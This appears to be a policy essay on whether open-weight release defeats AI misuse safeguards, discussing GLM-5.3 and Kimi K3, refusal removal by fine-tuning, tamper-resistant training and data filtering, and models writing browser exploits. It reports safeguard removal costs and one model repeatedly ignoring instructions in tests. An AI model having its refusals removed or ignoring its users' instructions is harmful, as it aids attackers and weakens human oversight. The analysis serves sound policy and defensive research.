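In the comparison with Claude, only the first technique tested the two companies' safeguards against each other, and Claude refused where GLM-5.3 mostly complied. The other two failed against Claude because outsiders can't use them on it. Those failures are good evidence for keeping weights on a server, but they don't show that Anthropic trains refusals that are harder to remove than Z.ai's. Claude's refusals might be just as easy to remove if somebody stole its weights.

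Removing GLM-5.3's refusals from the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth roughly $4,400. Afterwards, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and its scores on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

That is more than a few throwaway accounts would cost but much less than the $17,000 in false identities from the earlier example. More importantly, only one person has to pay it. A criminal who gets past a provider's identity checks gets access for one account, while someone who removes a model's refusals can post the altered model for anyone to download. According to Vonk, altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

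Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, makes this objection and adds that the report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, but he thinks the concern may be genuine. Anthropic's interest is a better reason to doubt the report's wording than its measurements. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before anyone altered it. Others can download the same weights and repeat the test, which they could not do with a claim about Claude's internals.

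### What the model can do once it agrees

A model that agrees to help a criminal may still lack the ability to do so. Anthropic tested this ability with ExploitBench, a public test based on known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

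In another session, an Anthropic researcher gave GLM-5.3 a day to work on a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. Anthropic also had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash build an attack from a known Chrome flaw, which took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's time. At Z.ai's prices for hosted use, this would have cost $20.40.

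The US government's assessment was less alarming. CAISI reported on September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks, but clearly behind the best American models, by about four months on its combined measure. Vonk gives GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score as 61.1%, compared with 100% for the best American model. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

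CAISI took GLM-5.3's best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American results available. GLM-5.3 can therefore be close to Mythos Preview and still well behind the best American results.

Z.ai's own tests support the same conclusion. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0%. Z.ai rated its model slightly ahead at finding and confirming flaws, as opposed to exploiting them.

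Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which could endanger its own users as well as their targets.

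The American models ran with their safeguards off in both governments' comparisons and in Anthropic's. That is the right way to measure capability, but it makes the hosted models look more useful to a criminal than they are, because ordinary customers get the strongest American models with refusals and filters in place, while anyone can get GLM-5.3 without them.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

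A model's safeguards can be weak before anyone publishes or alters its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation published on July 23, found that the model's safeguards stopped neither exploit development nor offensive operations.

Moonshot still controlled the weights then, and could have trained the model to refuse more or put a stricter filter in front of it. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict what it produces, but won't necessarily do so.

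Kimi K3 attempted the attacks it was asked to carry out, but it was not very good at them. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and did not reach the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average. The evaluators also gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert around 20 hours to take over. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

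The model completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would often be harder to attack. These results are preliminary, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

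### Altered copies

In November 2026, the publication Transformer counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues had already reported thousands of such text models.

The count is evidence that removal is routine, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows. Uploaders label their own models, and some of the alterations may not work well. Many entries may be copies of one model in different sizes or file formats. Others are probably too weak to help with anything dangerous. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. For example, models refuse legitimate requests from security workers and biologists.

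Hugging Face had this problem. When it investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards kept leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The security tester from the example could do the same, and without a vetted account may find an open-weight model more useful than a hosted model that is better but declines the work.

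Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A usage policy was unlikely to prevent this, because making such material is already a crime in many countries.

### What a repository can refuse

A website that distributes models can decline to host altered ones, which makes them harder to find. It can also close users' accounts.

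Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised an effort to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai's advance notice probably helped them, but even without the notice, anyone who had already downloaded a model could have posted it elsewhere.

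Hugging Face removed some such tools after journalists reported them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in 2026 that the site still hosted many others, and that most of the users named in its earlier investigation apparently still had accounts. A repository that removes files one at a time but leaves the uploaders' accounts open deters much less than it could.

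A stricter repository would still put off many casual users, as Bengio and colleagues expect when a site deletes a model's files.

### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model can do almost everything the provider of a closed model can, including checking identities and closing accounts. It can also serve a version with its refusals intact and prevent customers from altering it.

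These controls apply only to the host's own customers, who can switch to another host. Switching can be easy, since Hugging Face advertises more than 45,000 models from outside providers through a single API. A criminal needs to find only one host that doesn't filter requests to the model, even if all the others do. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can require every cloud company that sells it to apply the same safeguards.

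Hosts may also do very little. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined Spaces, a Hugging Face service that runs small AI applications on its servers, and found almost no safeguards against making intimate images of people without their consent. Hugging Face could have acted as a gatekeeper, because requests passed through its servers, but it didn't.

A company that rents a customer a bare server knows who is paying and can end the rental, but it doesn't ordinarily read what the customer's own programs send to each other. It knows less about the customer than a company hosting the model would, and almost nothing about how the customer uses the model.

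### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also restrict a model temporarily before publishing it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

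A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of model weights. The researcher saw a sign that Chinese developers' risk management was "becoming more sophisticated", according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

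Z.ai said it had protected the model with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two protections depend on a server. Only the third is part of the weights, and Anthropic removed it for $4,400. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

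The delay may still have been worthwhile. It let the partners look for flaws before criminals had the same tool. It also gave Z.ai a chance to change its mind if testing went badly, which is why Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among their safeguards for open-weight models. But two weeks is short. The first Glasswing partners took about two months to find their 10,000 serious flaws, and after someone finds a flaw, maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it. A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but people who wanted the model for other uses would have had to wait longer.

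### The criminal with downloaded weights

The criminal in the example who runs an open-weight model on a rented machine has no account with the developer, and no filter checks the request unless the criminal installs one.

The model may refuse at first if the request sounds malicious. But a criminal can reword the request as often as necessary, or download a free copy of the model that someone else has already altered.

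GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so the main expense is hardware. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per chip per hour. If the model needs eight chips, as Llama 3.1 405B does in compressed form, two days of work would cost a little under $800. This rough estimate suggests that the cost will stop amateurs more often than organised criminals.

The remaining obstacle is the model's ability. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in about 12% of its attempts on ExploitBench. Trying again helps with some flaws but not others, so the criminal can't count on success with this vulnerability. Chrome is unusually well defended, and older business software may be much easier to attack.

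Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that no provider can see someone who uses a model on their own machine. In the 2026 misuse cases it published, Anthropic could tell the authorities and other companies what it had learned, but Z.ai would have no such information about a criminal who runs its model locally.

This also makes it hard to tell how often such attacks happen. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that on October 6, more than a month after the model's release, Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is some evidence against a sudden wave of disasters, which victims would have noticed. It is weaker evidence against a moderate increase, because a victim who finds an intruder in the network usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the intruder's code.

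Investigators would have to start from traces on the victim's computers or the payment records of the company that rented out the machine. The victim's best protection is to patch the vulnerability before the criminal's code works.

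## The argument that publishing weights ends restriction

A criminal who runs a downloaded model needs nobody's permission and leaves no record with the developer. Critics of open-weight release generalize from such cases. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that keeping bad actors away from a model can work for a closed model such as Claude, but not for an open one, which they can access by default.

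The full argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. API gating works only while the provider controls the weights.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals.
3. A usage policy can't deter people whom nobody can observe.
   - So none of the three mechanisms binds a determined person who holds the weights.
4. The model gives such people abilities they could not otherwise get.
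   - So publishing the weights raises the risk of harm.

Someone could agree that nobody can restrict a determined holder of the weights and still favour publication because the model adds little to what criminals can already do. The last step also relies on an unlisted assumption that attackers gain more from the model than defenders do. Otherwise publication would not raise the overall risk, because defenders get the same model. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors but can also help defenders.

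### Who can run the largest models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which needs eight specialised chips to run in compressed form. If the requirement grows in proportion, Kimi K3 would need about 55, at a cost of nearly $1.4 million. Few people will buy that many, so most users depend on a hosting company, which can filter their requests and close their accounts.

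The weights are also only part of a working system. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook mentioned earlier, often defends open models. His *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) pointed out that using a model on the scale of Mythos also takes computing power and software that lets the model use tools.

But a criminal can rent the chips for about $2 each per hour. Renting 55 would cost about $110 an hour, or roughly $5,300 for two days. That would stop a bored teenager, but probably not a gang that expects a large ransom. Running the smaller GLM-5.3 for the same two days would cost under $800.

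Hosting companies have also made little use of their ability to restrict the models they run. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had GLM-5.3 build attacks on the Firefox browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that no provider's safeguards stopped them, including those of Z.ai, the model's developer. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

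Because the hardware is expensive, many ordinary users still rely on a host, which may run a filter. The cost does little to restrict a determined user with a few thousand dollars.

### Refusals that resist removal

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the model so that such attempts make less progress. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known version, TAR, in 2024.

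*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method was fragile and needed a lot of computing power. Earlier studies had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

The researchers tested circuit breaking instead, which had done best in an earlier comparison. It changes the model so that harmful examples no longer produce their usual internal activity, while harmless examples still do. This suppressed the unwanted knowledge well at first, but the protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company adapting the model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

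Casper and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

How expensive removing a model's safeguards must be to deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals. If a better defence raised that to $440,000, most criminals would give up, but a government's hackers might not. Only one attacker would have to pay, since copies of the modified model would spread.

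### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, where an attacker can uncover it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text, and removed documents about dual-use biology before training the others.

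Their filter checked each document against a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went into the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A second version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

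The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Such tests can overstate knowledge. On the original version, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

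The filtered models also resisted learning the missing subject when the researchers trained them on it for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The researchers report that other methods fail within several hundred steps at most.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip per hour. A bigger model would cost more to retrain, but an organised group could also spend far more than $70, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would perform against a better-funded attack.

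Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody supplies. The filtered models answered well when the request included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two defences together were generally stronger than either alone, but an attack that combined two approaches defeated every version. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where a model could connect many passages and help when something goes wrong.

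The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in commercial models. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely say how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic. Filtering does not produce a lasting tendency to refuse, because a tendency isn't a set of facts that a developer can leave out.

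Filtering is harder still in cybersecurity, because security testers, criminals and the programmers who fix software all need the same knowledge of how it fails. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's attack skills without also removing its defensive ones.

Maier reports that before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately lowered it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still found the model about equal to Claude Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. The model refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Breaking into a network takes more than writing exploits,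 so Moonshot may have reduced that one skill without much affecting the others.

### Liability and duties on hosts

The law can apply to people who never accepted a usage policy, including someone who got the weights from a friend. But harsher penalties don't help much if nobody can find the offender. In the earlier example, a company misusing downloaded weights had a 0.1% chance of having to pay $1 million, an expected loss of $1,000. Raising the damages to $10 million would increase the expected loss to $10,000, while raising the chance of a penalty to 5%, with damages still at $1 million, would increase it to $50,000.

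Duties on hosts could raise that chance. In January 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would give investigators a name to connect with a rented machine, but it wouldn't show what the customer ran on it. Lawmakers could go further with companies that host the model itself, because those companies can see the requests. Neither duty would affect someone who owns the hardware or rents it in a country without such rules.

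Another possibility is to make developers responsible for what other people do with their models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms, including harms from many altered copies. Such a law gives developers a reason to think harder before publishing a model, but no control over it afterwards. It would also mostly affect developers that the courts can reach, so American companies might publish less while the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot kept publishing.

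The premise about unobservable users therefore needs qualifying, because the law can make more users observable, particularly businesses and customers of large cloud companies. It can't do this for the most determined users. The argument's first conclusion is about those users, so it holds up reasonably well against these objections.

### How much a published model adds

Showing that a model gives criminals new abilities requires comparing it with the tools they already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes measuring marginal risk, the risk a published model adds beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools.

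Their test has six parts: what the threat is, how serious it would be without open models, what defences already exist, what evidence shows that open models make the threat worse, how easily defenders could respond, and what the analysis assumes. When they applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

A criminal who wants attack code has other options, including code already posted online, a hired hacker and a jailbroken hosted model. Many criminals may not need anything new. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that opportunistic attackers still have plenty of flaws to exploit that have been known for years. He had seen no rise in attacks on previously unknown flaws, but he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to do the whole job.

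Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it was slightly better at biology but didn't substantially advance what was already available.

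This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because it assumes that somebody will remove the refusals. But people may later find ways to get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw. The finding also applies to gpt-oss, not to the much stronger open models of 2026.

Comparing each new model only with those already published can also miss increases in risk that add up over several releases. Suppose attackers succeed 4% of the time, and a developer considers a model safe to publish if it adds no more than 3 percentage points. Six releases in a row, each from a different developer and each adding 2 points, would all pass, yet together they would raise the success rate from 4% to 16%. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this, but then the sixth developer is held responsible for the increases caused by the other five.

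### Nathan Lambert's objection

In "The cyber risk discourse is broken", a post from early October 2026, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had not had the visible effects that would be expected if the most alarming version of the argument were true. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview so alarming in April, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's publication there was little public evidence that much had changed.

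Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more cybersecurity incidents, but thought the increase would look like an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also complained that people who warned of disaster had in effect made a testable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

A run of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

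The Epoch AI experiment, published the same day, is the best evidence that the danger is real. When a software maker publishes a fix, it can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the fix. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, using only information available when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

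The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000. They also spent about $100,000 on attacking Chrome, but the model failed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Lambert adds that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get victims to visit the page.

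Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, agrees that there had been no major damage by late October, but explains it differently, saying that most of the important hacks so far had come from professional testers and other well-meaning hackers. He calls this "borrowed time" and expects it to run out.

The matter is hard to settle from the public record, because two months is a short time and victims rarely know which model an attacker used. The flaws disclosed in October don't clearly support either side, because a defender who finds and reports a flaw makes software safer. Some of the people who found those flaws may also have used closed models.

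Lambert and his critics disagree less about the argument's conclusion than the tone of the debate suggests. He accepts that leaked weights would have caused a clear increase in incidents, and therefore that publication can raise the risk of harm, but he rejects the prediction of a catastrophe. On present evidence, he seems right about the size of the harm so far, but the Firefox results are a good reason not to assume that it will stay that size.

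### How long closed release can hold

The opposite claim, that developers could solve the problem by keeping their weights private, doesn't hold for a single developer, because others may publish a model that is nearly as good. The effect of keeping weights private then depends on how soon others publish.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

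Epoch AI combined several tests into one score and got a similar result for GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open models.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
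| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | General | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | General | 6 |

These figures come from different tests, so the differences between rows don't show a trend. AISI's two figures are more comparable, and they suggest that the gap narrowed after 2025. In December, AISI said the gap had "broadly held" since July. The true gap may be larger than any of these figures, because laboratories often have stronger unreleased models.

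Gating has delayed public access to a model's abilities by about five months in each of two recent cases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and says that GLM-5.3, published in late August, gave anyone access to similar abilities. Mythos 5 went to selected partners in June, and on November 4 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks.

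A five-month lead can help defenders if they use it well. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. Hospitals and factories often take much longer to update their equipment, so a five-month lead may not help them much.

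These measurements leave out the hosted models' safeguards, so there may be no gap for a criminal without a vetted account. GLM-5.3 can be months behind in ability and still be the most useful model such a person can get.

Several security writers have concluded that governments and companies should stop relying on keeping capable models from attackers. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these AI abilities from malicious users. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* likewise calls for a debate that doesn't centre on keeping attackers away from the best models.

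That goes a little too far, since denying access for five months gives defenders their head start. Lasting denial would require every capable developer, including those in China, to keep its weights private and prevent theft and distillation. Few people openly propose this. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights but haven't asked for a full ban. Anthropic did not sign a public letter in favour of open weights. It said it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but didn't say what should happen when the best open models all have them.

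### What open weights are good for

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks, including limiting research into how models work internally. The finding that refusal depends on a single internal feature came from research on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also needs them for some of its own safety work.

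Privacy is another benefit. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't send patients' or clients' information to an AI company, so it avoids the dispute over whether Anthropic may keep conversations for 30 days.

A provider also cannot change or withdraw a model that a customer has downloaded. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, a business with its own copy of an open model could have kept working.

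Open models are often cheaper, too. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always completed, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI didn't run the open models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ. Low prices also benefit criminals, but legitimate users far outnumber them.

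Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. Shevlane replied that publishing a model gives people no say over how others use it. That is true, but it doesn't help a company or country that depends on two or three foreign providers and worries about losing access. Commercial interests affect both sides of this debate. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they need. Dario Amodei, who urges caution, sells access to closed models.

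Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous abilities. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records can use a model that is poor at hacking, and many safety researchers can work with one that is a year old. The case for publishing the weights of models like these is strong, because they add little to what criminals already have.

Independence is harder to achieve with older models, because a country that fears losing access to Claude will want a substitute that is almost as good. A model that good at writing software will probably also be good at finding flaws in it. Its developer could give defenders access first and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did, but Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders little time. A longer delay would keep the customers who most want their own copy dependent for longer.
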